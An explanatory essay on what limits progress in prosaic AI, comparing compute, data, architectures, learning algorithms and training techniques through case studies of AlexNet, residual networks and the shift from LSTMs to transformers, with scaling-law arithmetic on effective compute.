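# What Limits Prosaic AI: Compute, Learning Algorithms, Training Techniques or Architectures

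## Prosaic AI and what could limit it

Prosaic AI is advanced artificial intelligence that developers build by extending current machine-learning methods, without a new theory of how intelligence works. Machine-learning software acquires its abilities from examples or practice, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the idea under this name in November 2016. He meant a system that could replicate human behaviour, but that people could build without learning anything fundamentally new about minds. The idea mattered to him because, if such a system is possible, people who worry about its safety can start work early, already knowing roughly what it will consist of. He put the chance that someone would build one at more than 10 percent.

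The definition rules out only AI that has to wait for a conceptual discovery. Christiano expected developers to learn many details along the way, such as which model designs and optimisation strategies work best, but he did not count these as new ideas about intelligence. The transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, appeared in 2017, the year after he wrote, and is still prosaic on any ordinary reading. The definition is vague about when a clever design becomes a new theory, which will matter below.

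Issawiki's short wiki page *Prosaic AI* describes the hypothesis that humans will make no conceptual breakthrough before they build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the range of human abilities). It distinguishes this from the stronger hypothesis that no such breakthrough exists. Under the weaker hypothesis, an AI system might still find the "secret sauce" later on its own. Asking what limits the present approach requires only the weaker hypothesis.

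### Four resources, and a fifth

If no new theory is coming, progress has to come from the ingredients already in use. It is convenient to divide these into compute, architecture, learning algorithm and training technique. A hobbyist training a small language model on a gaming computer can illustrate all four. The model has 10 million parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The hobbyist has a collection of children's stories totaling 200 million tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one.

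Compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the standard approximation

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is easy to account for: each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and working out the correction afterwards costs about twice as much again. The hobbyist's run therefore takes 6 × 10⁷ × (2 × 10⁸), or 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A graphics chip that sustains 10 trillion operations per second gets through that in twenty minutes. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which is some eight billion times as much. Training is also only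 part of the bill. The hobbyist will spend experiment compute on trial runs before settling on a design, and inference compute every time the finished model writes a story.

A model's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input and the way its parts connect. The hobbyist could choose a recurrent network, which processes one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, or a transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets it draw directly on whichever earlier tokens matter most. Both could be trained on the same stories and have the same number of parameters.

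The learning algorithm is the signal and rule by which experience changes the model. In next-word prediction, the model guesses the next token of a story, and the program shifts the weights to make the actual next token a little more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole story, a judge or checker scores it, and the program makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

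Training technique covers how one fits a given architecture to a given signal. It mainly concerns the optimiser, the procedure that sets how far each weight moves after each mistake. It also includes the starting values of the weights, the schedule on which the steps shrink, and the ratio of data to model size. Getting these details wrong can make training fail. For example, if the steps are too large, the errors explode and the model never produces a sentence, and if they are too small, the twenty minutes run out before it can.

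The borders between these resources are blurry. A residual connection, for example, changes a layer's output from f(x) to x + f(x), so that the input passes through alongside whatever the layer computes. This changes the model's structure, so it counts as architecture, but its main purpose is to make very deep networks trainable by giving the correction signal a direct route back to the early layers. People who sort by structure will therefore credit the gain to a different resource than people who sort by purpose. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning is also hard to classify, since it changes the learning algorithm and makes the finished model use more compute per answer.

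None of the four covers the stories themselves. If the hobbyist swaps them for duplicated web pages and cookie notices, the model gets worse although nothing else has changed. Data has to go on the list as a fifth resource, and it may be a large one. Bengio and colleagues name compute, algorithmic advances and data as the three drivers of progress, and report that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. The research organisation Epoch AI, in an essay for its newsletter, goes further and suggests that better data may explain the bulk of what people usually call algorithmic progress. Its most striking example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of the training compute. (That 3 percent leaves out the cost of training the teacher, so the example shows how cheaply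 one can copy a capability, which is different from how cheaply one can create it.)

Other people divide the factors differently. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive recalled a list of seven things that matter, from a document he wrote in 2017: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two items about numerical stability. Most of these correspond to the five resources, but the list leaves out architecture. Amodei thought that clever new methods matter very little, so the omission is a claim about AI progress that historical cases can test.

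### Scaling laws and effective compute

Comparing such different resources requires a common unit, and the usual one comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. In terms of compute, a simple version reads

L = E + A / C^α.

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants fitted to a series of training runs. Suppose α is 0.05. Then every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The first tenfold increase takes off 11 percent, and the next takes off 11 percent of what is left, at ten times the price. (The formula also presumes a sensible division of the compute between model size and data, which took researchers some time to get right.)

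A fitted law describes one method. When someone improves the method, the compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which the improvement cuts the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a better optimiser reaches the same loss in a third of the operations, the gain is 3. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain. A developer with 10 times the compute and a 3-fold gain has 30 times the effective compute, and should do about as well as someone who used the old method with 30 times the operations.

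*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives an early version of this accounting. It compared the compute used to train the models of 2018 with the compute that would have been needed to scale up the models of 2012 until they could do the same things. It estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million over those six years, but left open whether hardware or algorithms contributed more.

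Later work has tried to measure software progress alone, meaning the growth in compute efficiency over time from better algorithms, techniques, architectures and data together. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and reports that error bars in the literature run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. These estimates are rough because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks saturate before anyone can follow a long trend on them. The estimates also largely miss improvements in post-training, the refinement of a model after its first round of learning, where much recent progress has occurred. It seems fairly likely that software progress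 is fast, but its exact rate is uncertain by an order of magnitude.

There is also a problem in the arithmetic itself. Multiplying compute by a gain of 3 assumes that the gain is 3 at every scale. But suppose that the new method changes the exponent in the scaling law from α to β, with the same floor E. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain g yields

g = K × C^(β/α − 1),

where K is a constant. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.06, the exponent is 0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain about four times as large. An improvement worth a factor of 3 on the hobbyist's computer would be worth 12 in a run a thousand times bigger. Such a scale-dependent improvement makes it hard to say how much of the resulting progress belongs to the idea and how much to the hardware, since without the hardware most of the gain would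 never have appeared.

### Bottlenecks and overhangs

Some inputs can substitute for each other. A hobbyist who wants to reach a particular loss by this evening can either buy a chip three times as fast or find an optimiser that uses a third of the compute. Other inputs are useful only in combination. A model with ten billion parameters and only two hundred stories to learn from will memorise the stories, and more chips won't help. A bottleneck is a scarce input that the others can't replace, so it holds progress back even while they grow. Most real cases fall between these extremes, and economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution.

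Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how hard a bottleneck can bite. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific work. If a fraction f of the work goes S times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S).

Suppose a research team spends 80 percent of its time on programming and 20 percent waiting for training runs to finish. An assistant that makes the programming 10 times faster speeds up the whole project 3.6 times, and waiting becomes the bottleneck, taking up about 70 percent of the time. Even an infinitely fast assistant would speed up the project only 5 times. These figures follow from Amdahl's law, which takes the mix of work as given. But a team for which programming takes almost no time might use extra programming to design smaller experiments that need less waiting, which would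 raise the maximum speedup. Whether teams can do this is an empirical question.

The opposite of a bottleneck is an overhang, an available stock of one resource that nobody can use well until another resource improves. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the growth of the AI industry, gives the example of graphics chips. Before the chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million of them a year, mostly for video games, and vast quantities of text were already in digital form. Once language models had proved useful, developers could draw on both. Overhangs are much easier to spot afterwards, since in 2015 the chip in a games console just looked like gaming hardware.

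### Which advance pulls the others along

The best-known answer is compute. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective "by a large margin". The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as though it were fixed, so they build in human knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but progress then plateaus and methods based on search and learning overtake it. Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go, which followed the same course twenty years later, as well as speech recognition and computer vision.

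The history is persuasive evidence against hand-built knowledge, but weaker evidence that compute alone sets the pace of progress. Search and learning are themselves methods, and somebody had to find versions of them that could use the extra hardware. Sutton writes of speech recognition that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". The other positions are about finding that means.

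One view is that the missing piece is a learning algorithm. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on sudden AI takeoff, argues that there is an undiscovered and fairly simple core of intelligence, far more compute-efficient than present systems, and cites the human brain as proof that such a thing can exist. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* adds that the brain runs a fundamentally different kind of learning algorithm, so the scaling laws of today's networks need not apply to it. If that is right, existing chips may already provide far more compute than such an algorithm needs. Patel raised a related worry with Amodei: a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that this is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens and people never see that many words, but guessed that it probably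 doesn't matter. A more efficient training signal for neural networks would still be prosaic AI, but a newly discovered core of intelligence looks a lot like the new theory that Christiano's definition excludes.

Another position is that compute at the present scale depends on investors, who pay for chips after they have seen an architecture or technique work. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, with the next generation projected at $1 billion to $10 billion, and warn that companies may cut back sharply if revenue disappoints. On this view, the roughly fivefold yearly growth of training compute is partly a result of earlier successes. One objection is that those successes also needed a good deal of compute.

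Perhaps, then, no single resource is the main driver of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes compute growth and algorithmic innovation as "tightly coupled". In its experiments, most individual innovations gave small efficiency gains that stayed the same at every scale. Together these gains came to less than a factor of 10, roughly a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from improvements whose benefit grows with compute. This is the best direct evidence for the coupled view, but as Epoch AI points out, it extrapolates a long way, from experiments at up to 10¹⁸ FLOP to conclusions at 10²³.

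General argument is unlikely to get much further, but the positions imply different orders of events. If compute leads, new methods should appear once hardware is cheap enough to run them. If demonstrations lead, spending on hardware should jump after a striking result. If a learning algorithm is what's missing, finding a better one should bring large gains on existing machines. The order of events doesn't prove causation, but it can count against a theory. So for each major advance, we should ask what was scarce, what relieved the scarcity, how large the gain was, and which resource changed next.

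## Image recognition, 2012 to 2015: graphics chips and trainable deep networks

By 1986 researchers had backpropagation, the procedure that still trains nearly all neural networks. But *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that nobody entered a deep network, meaning one with many layers, in the first two years of the main public image recognition contest, 2010 and 2011. One team did in 2012 and won easily, and by 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks. The learning algorithm had been around for twenty-six years by 2012, so something else must have been scarce.

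### Why deep networks were hard to train

Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes it through a fixed function g. To train the network, a program runs an image through it and compares the answer with the correct label. The program then works backwards from the error, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight moved a little. Then it moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

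The trouble is that the chain rule multiplies. Take a chain of n layers with one unit each, where unit k receives the input xₖ = wₖhₖ₋₁ and puts out hₖ = g(xₖ). The signal that arrives at the bottom is

∂L/∂h₀ = ∂L/∂hₙ × w₁g′(x₁) × w₂g′(x₂) × … × wₙg′(xₙ).

A traditional choice for g is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose slope g′ is at most 0.25. If every weight is 1 and every unit is at its steepest point, a quarter of the signal is left after one layer, about a thousandth after five and about a millionth after ten. Away from that point the signal shrinks faster. At an input of 4 the slope is about 0.018, so two such layers cut the signal more than 3,000-fold. The layers nearest the image then hardly learn, although all the layers above depend on them. Larger weights can counteract the shrinkage, but they are risky. If each layer doubled the signal, ten layers would multiply it about a thousandfold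 and training would become unstable.

Sepp Hochreiter described this vanishing gradient in 1991. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether deep networks simply needed more training time. They trained plain networks with up to nine hidden layers by ordinary backpropagation, using a graphics chip that ran the training about 40 times faster than a standard processor. They distorted the 60,000 training images differently before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The best network got 0.35 percent of the test digits wrong, against 0.39 percent for the best earlier method, which was more complicated. Training that network took 114 hours and would have taken about six months on a standard processor.

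Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their result supports this, but the task was a favourable one, because the digits measured only 28 by 28 pixels and distorting them gave an almost endless supply of data. Technique also helped. Their units used a scaled version of the tanh function, whose slope at the centre is about 1.14, so the signal tended to shrink much less than in the sigmoid example.

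### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million photographs that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled by hand. The contest used 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories. An entry could name five candidates for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which the right label was not among them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' paper, explains that the contest allowed five answers so that a program could name "apple" without penalty when a photograph labelled "strawberry" contained both. The winners in 2010 and 2011 trained a fairly simple classifier on visual features that people had designed, and their top-5 errors were 28.2 and 25.8 percent.

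AlexNet, the 2012 winner, learned its features from raw pixels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) describes a network with eight layers and 60 million weights. The first five are convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image and so need far fewer weights than fully connected layers. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics chips, a model sold to gamers. The entry had a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

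The 15.3 percent error rate slightly overstates the network's accuracy, because it comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million images. Averaging five networks without the extra data gave 16.4 percent, the figure that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for AlexNet. A single network got 18.2 percent, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

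### What compute, data and technique each contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their most important design feature. It computes max(0, x), so its slope is 1 for any positive input, and the g′ terms in the product above no longer shrink the signal. In a test on a small four-layer network, ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than tanh units. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs.

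This can be roughly compared with the contribution of the chips. If ordinary processors were 40 times slower, as in the digit experiments, AlexNet would have taken about seven months to train on them. With the chips but without ReLUs, it would have taken about a month, and without either, about three and a half years. Both ratios come from other networks, so these durations are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that compute made the larger difference and that the two gains multiplied. A team could conceivably have waited a month for a result, but hardly three and a half years, especially as researchers need many trial runs to find a design that works.

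The amount of labelled data also limited how large a network was worth training. Earlier collections held tens of thousands of labelled images, and even 1.2 million were too few for a network with 60 million weights. The network overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced overfitting by training on random crops and mirror images. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the layers with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it used more compute to make up for having too little data.

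Larger networks and more training data reduced the error further. Spreading the network over a second chip, with twice as many filters in most of the convolutional layers, cut the top-5 error by 1.2 points. Adding a layer and training first on the full 15 million images cut a single network's error by 1.6 points. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results simply from waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets.

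But every team in the 2010 contest had access to the same training images, and Nvidia had made its graphics chips much easier to program in 2007 by releasing the CUDA programming system. So by 2010 the field had more data and compute available than it was using. It lacked a working combination of the two and a reason to believe one was worth building.

### Normalisation and residual connections

After 2012 researchers wanted more layers, and training techniques again became the limit. ReLUs deal with the slopes in the product, but the weights can still make it shrink or grow. Careful initialisation prevents this at the start of training. If a unit adds up n inputs with random weights of variance v, the variance of its signal is multiplied by about nv. With 100 inputs and weights of typical size 0.05, nv is 0.25, so the signal halves at each layer, whereas weights of typical size 0.1 keep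 it steady. ReLUs need somewhat larger weights because they discard the negative half of the signal. However, initialisation only sets the starting weights, and training soon changes them.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, therefore rescaled the signals throughout training. For each unit, their method takes the inputs across the current batch of images, subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

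x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, followed by y = γx̂ + β.

The network learns γ and β, so it can undo the rescaling where that helps. Doubling all the weights of a layer does not change its output, because σ doubles too. This makes large training steps much safer.

In the paper's main result, an image classifier called Inception reached the same accuracy in 2.1 million training steps instead of 31 million, a 14-fold reduction. Normalisation alone reduced the number to 13.3 million. The rest of the reduction came from a fivefold larger step size and several smaller changes, such as removing dropout. Much of this further gain also depended on normalisation, because the original network's weights overflowed at the larger step size. Ioffe and Szegedy also used normalisation to train a version with the older sigmoid units, which reached 69.8 percent accuracy, only a few points below the ReLU version, but never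 did better than guessing without normalisation.

Even with vanishing gradients largely under control, adding layers could make a network worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on a set of small photographs. The 56-layer network did worse even on the images it had trained on, so overfitting can't be the explanation. The larger network had enough capacity to match the smaller one, because adding 36 layers that pass on their input unchanged to the trained 20-layer network would produce a 56-layer network that does exactly as well. Training failed to find that solution or any other as good.

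"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" introduced residual connections, which add a block's input x to the output of its layers, giving x + f(x). A block that has nothing to add only has to push f towards zero, whereas a plain block has to learn to reproduce its input. On ImageNet, going from 18 to 34 layers raised a plain network's error rate, counting only its first guess, from 27.9 to 28.5 percent. With residual connections, which required no additional weights, the same increase in depth lowered the error rate from 27.9 to 25.0 percent.

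Residual connections are usually said to help because they give the correction signal a direct route. The slope of x + f(x) is 1 + f′(x), so the signal survives even where f′ is close to zero. That may be part of the explanation, but He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the problem in their plain networks, which already used batch normalisation and had gradients of a healthy size. Training three times as long didn't help. They guessed that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly and left the cause open. Residual connections may also be only a partial solution. In the simplified networks of *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.5 times worse without residual connections and 1.5 times worse with them.

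He and colleagues won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57 percent, using an ensemble that included networks of 152 layers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits them as the first to beat the human error rate of about 5 percent, although Ioffe and Szegedy had reported 4.8 percent earlier that year. He and colleagues also trained a network of 1,202 layers on the small photographs. It learned its training images almost perfectly but did worse on new ones than a network of 110 layers, probably because 50,000 images were too few for a network that size, which made data the constraint again.

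### More compute, and less of it for the same result

The most visible change after AlexNet was in compute. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known systems. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, some forty times as much as the hobbyist's story model, and the 152-layer residual network took about twenty times as much as AlexNet. VGG, a leading network of 2014 without residual connections, took close to the same compute as the residual network, but its best single-network error was 7.1 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for the residual network. So better technique and architecture brought a large gain at roughly equal compute, though the compute estimates may be off by a factor of two or three.

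The compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, roughly the pace from 1959 to 2012, it would have grown 7-fold. OpenAI attributed the growth partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most notable results used one to eight chips. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100, and splitting the work among more chips brought diminishing returns until methods such as much larger batches raised the limit.

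The break around 2012 fits the view that spending follows demonstrations. But it isn't a clean test, because graphics chips also became common in machine learning around then, and the earlier estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, objected that growth at such a rate would soon become unaffordable. Growth has since slowed to about fivefold a year, half the rate OpenAI measured.

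OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less training compute than AlexNet used in 2012, which means the compute required had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, cheaper hardware alone would have cut the cost of training about 11-fold. EfficientNet, the most efficient network, needed about half as much compute as AlexNet for each pass through the training images, and it needed 4 passes instead of 90.

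The full paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, attributes the gain to batch normalisation, residual connections, sparser connections, better choices of network size and automated architecture search, largely on indirect evidence. The factor of 44 is also rather sensitive to choices about training and measurement. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and using that point as the baseline reduces the factor to 30. Smoothing the schedule of step sizes often improved the measured efficiency of the later networks two- to fourfold. The measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own saving over scaling up the methods of 2011, which may have been a larger gain.

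The 7.5 million-fold growth in effective compute is the 300,000-fold growth in compute multiplied by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, the value for 2018. That efficiency gain is for image classifiers trained with a minute fraction of AlphaGo Zero's compute, so it may not hold for runs as large as AlphaGo Zero's or for other tasks.

These figures also count only the final training run. Part of EfficientNet's efficiency came from a program that searched for good architectures, and such searches can take a lot of compute. One early search took 4,000 to 5,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, by OpenAI's 2018 estimates. Some of the fall in training compute therefore depended on first having a great deal of compute for experiments.

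## From LSTMs to transformers: a change of architecture

The techniques that made deep image networks trainable did less for networks that handled language. Those networks read one token at a time, so much of a fast chip sat idle waiting for the result of the previous token. In 2017 the transformer removed most of this waiting from training. The earlier language networks are probably the clearest case of an architecture limiting the use of compute that already existed. The size of the gain from switching to transformers depends on how much compute is used.

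### How an LSTM reads

The standard language network of the mid-2010s was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It keeps a list of numbers, the cell state c, as its memory of what it has read. At token t it updates this memory and computes an output h:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜuₜ, followed by hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ).

Here uₜ is new information from the current token. The gates f, i and o take values between 0 and 1: f sets how much old memory to keep, i how much new information to add, and o how much of the result to pass on. If f stays close to 1, the memory lasts for many steps, and so does the correction signal during training. This was Hochreiter's solution to the vanishing gradient problem he had described six years earlier.

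Suppose a story opens with a key hidden under a bridge, and 200 tokens later a girl goes back for it. The LSTM can predict the word "key" only if its memory has kept the key through 200 updates, most of them about something else. The network also computes its gates from the previous output hₜ₋₁, so step 200 can't begin until step 199 has finished. A graphics chip can do thousands of multiplications at once, but an LSTM processing a single story never has that many ready at the same time. Training on many stories in parallel helps, but the chip's memory limits how many it can process at once.

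### How attention works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running memory altogether. In their transformer, each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It scores token j's relevance to token i by multiplying i's query with j's key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with those weights:

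sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, wᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ e^(sᵢₘ), outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ.

If three earlier tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, they get weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. When the girl comes back to the bridge, the word "key" can get a high weight whether it appeared 20 tokens ago or 200. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the query, keeps the scores moderate. If d is 64 and the entries are random with a typical size of 1, undivided scores would have a typical size of 8. A single token would then often get nearly all the weight, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients would become extremely small.

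None of these scores depends on the output for the previous token. During training the whole story is available, so the chip can process all 200 positions together in a few large matrix multiplications. A mask hides the later tokens from each position so the model can't see the one it is supposed to predict. The trained model still has to write a new story one token at a time, so processing positions together mostly speeds up training.

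The transformer also drew on the image networks. Vaswani and colleagues put a residual connection and normalisation around every attention step, and used ReLUs in the feedforward layers between them. An architecture with so many layers might not have trained well a few years earlier.

### What longer texts cost

Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of pairs it has to score, while the work of an LSTM only doubles. This hardly mattered for the short sentences used in translation. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that an attention layer needs fewer operations than a recurrent one as long as the text has fewer tokens than the layer has units.

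One can work out when it starts to matter. A transformer layer of width h has about 12h² weights. At 6 FLOP per weight, training therefore costs 72h² per token, which is the part that the formula C ≈ 6ND counts. *CWM* (2025), which derives the cost of training a code-writing model, puts the additional cost of masked attention at 6sh per token, where s is the length of the text. The total is

72h² × (1 + s/(12h)).

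(*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) has 6h instead of 12h because its count includes the pairs that the mask hides.) For a model of width 4,096 and texts of 4,096 tokens, attention adds about 8 percent to the layer's computation. At 49,000 tokens it doubles the computation, and at a million tokens it takes twenty times as much as everything else in the layer. The finished model also has to store the keys and values of the entire text while it writes, whereas an LSTM's memory stays the same size.

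### The translation results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation and scored it by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The most direct comparison with LSTMs is with GNMT, Google's LSTM-based translation system. From English to German, GNMT scored 24.6 after an estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, while the large transformer scored 28.4 with the same amount. A smaller transformer, trained for twelve hours on eight chips, scored 27.3 with a seventh of that compute (3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP). It also beat an ensemble of GNMT models that used 55 times as much compute and scored 26.3.

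The results for French were less one-sided. The large transformer scored 41.0, compared with 39.9 for a single GNMT model that used six times as much compute. The GNMT ensemble scored slightly higher, at 41.2, but used 48 times as much compute as the large transformer. The smaller transformer scored 38.1, below the single GNMT model.

These figures are estimates of chip time. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the hours of training by the number of chips and an assumed speed per chip, so the estimate includes the idle half of a chip when a network uses only the other half. The figures therefore combine two advantages of the transformer, which may need fewer operations and performs them faster. Separating the two requires counting the operations.

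### Measuring the gain in operations

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Many published improvements might together account for that gain, if each contributed a little.

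They tested the list with ablation experiments. In a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, they replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the step size, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving the normalisation step from after each block to before it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, the largest saving from any change to the transformer itself. A newer way of marking each token's position gave a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function 1.17, and changes to the step-size schedule less than 1.05. The papers that introduced such improvements generally reported larger gains than later papers found.

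The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four components reverted at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient, but they measured a factor of 1.33. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted lines gives 2.7, so the measurement is not very precise. They offer the analogy of a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit.

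So eight years of refinements to the transformer appear to have helped rather little, at least at this scale. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data*, which covers the years since 2019, gives some independent support. It finds that between GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the much later OLMo-2, improvements in training text made more of a difference than improvements in model recipes, though it calls it naive to conclude that the model work was unimportant. But GPT-2 was already a transformer, so this comparison can't show how much the switch from LSTMs helped.

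In scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million on the same web text, using 40 tokens per weight. They chose the step size separately for each architecture. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as many to reach 4.4. Epoch AI puts the transformer's training compute at these two losses at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The modern and retro transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at almost the same rate.

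### Why the gain grows

A revised version of the study reports the fitted lines. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, the transformer's loss falls as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067). With ten times the compute, the transformer loses 19 percent of its removable loss and the LSTM 14 percent. To achieve the same reduction as the transformer, the LSTM needs not 10 times but

10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24

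times the compute. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's budget therefore makes its lead 2.4 times as large. From 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP this raises a gain of 6.3 to about 24, close to the 26 that Gundlach and colleagues report.

By the same arithmetic, the gain grows about 1,300-fold over the eight tenfold steps from 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP, reaching about 8,000. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly where the study puts the 2025 frontier, the gain is about 10,000. Gundlach and colleagues include a further factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, discussed below, for a total of 21,400.

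They attribute a factor of 846 to the move from LSTMs to early transformers and nearly 10 to Chinchilla rebalancing, a better division of compute between model size and data. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the two changes make up 91 percent of the total. For the compute available in 2023, the revised version puts the total at 3,360 and the share of the two changes at 88 percent. The experiments kept the ratio of data to model size fixed, so they measured the difference between the architectures directly, but the share for rebalancing comes from a published formula for the loss.

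This changes what a rate of software progress means. Measured against an LSTM, a series of ever larger transformers with experts improves by about 63 percent a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series has a constant gain of 2 and makes no progress at all after the first model. Nobody has to discover anything for the first number to keep rising, but somebody has to keep buying chips. (Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers this part of a plausible argument either for or against explosive progress through automated research, depending on what else one assumes.)

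### How far to trust the line

The main objection is still the long extrapolation from small experiments. It is longest for the LSTMs, which according to Epoch AI were trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusion about 10²³ FLOP extends their trend at least a millionfold. Even the figure of 26 seems to need some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need 26 × 3 × 10¹⁶, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, to match that transformer, several times more than any LSTM in the study used. Gundlach told Epoch AI that the project was short of compute.

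Small errors in the slopes greatly change an estimate extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent in either direction, holding the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain throughout that range, so the finding about their share is more robust than the estimate of the total.

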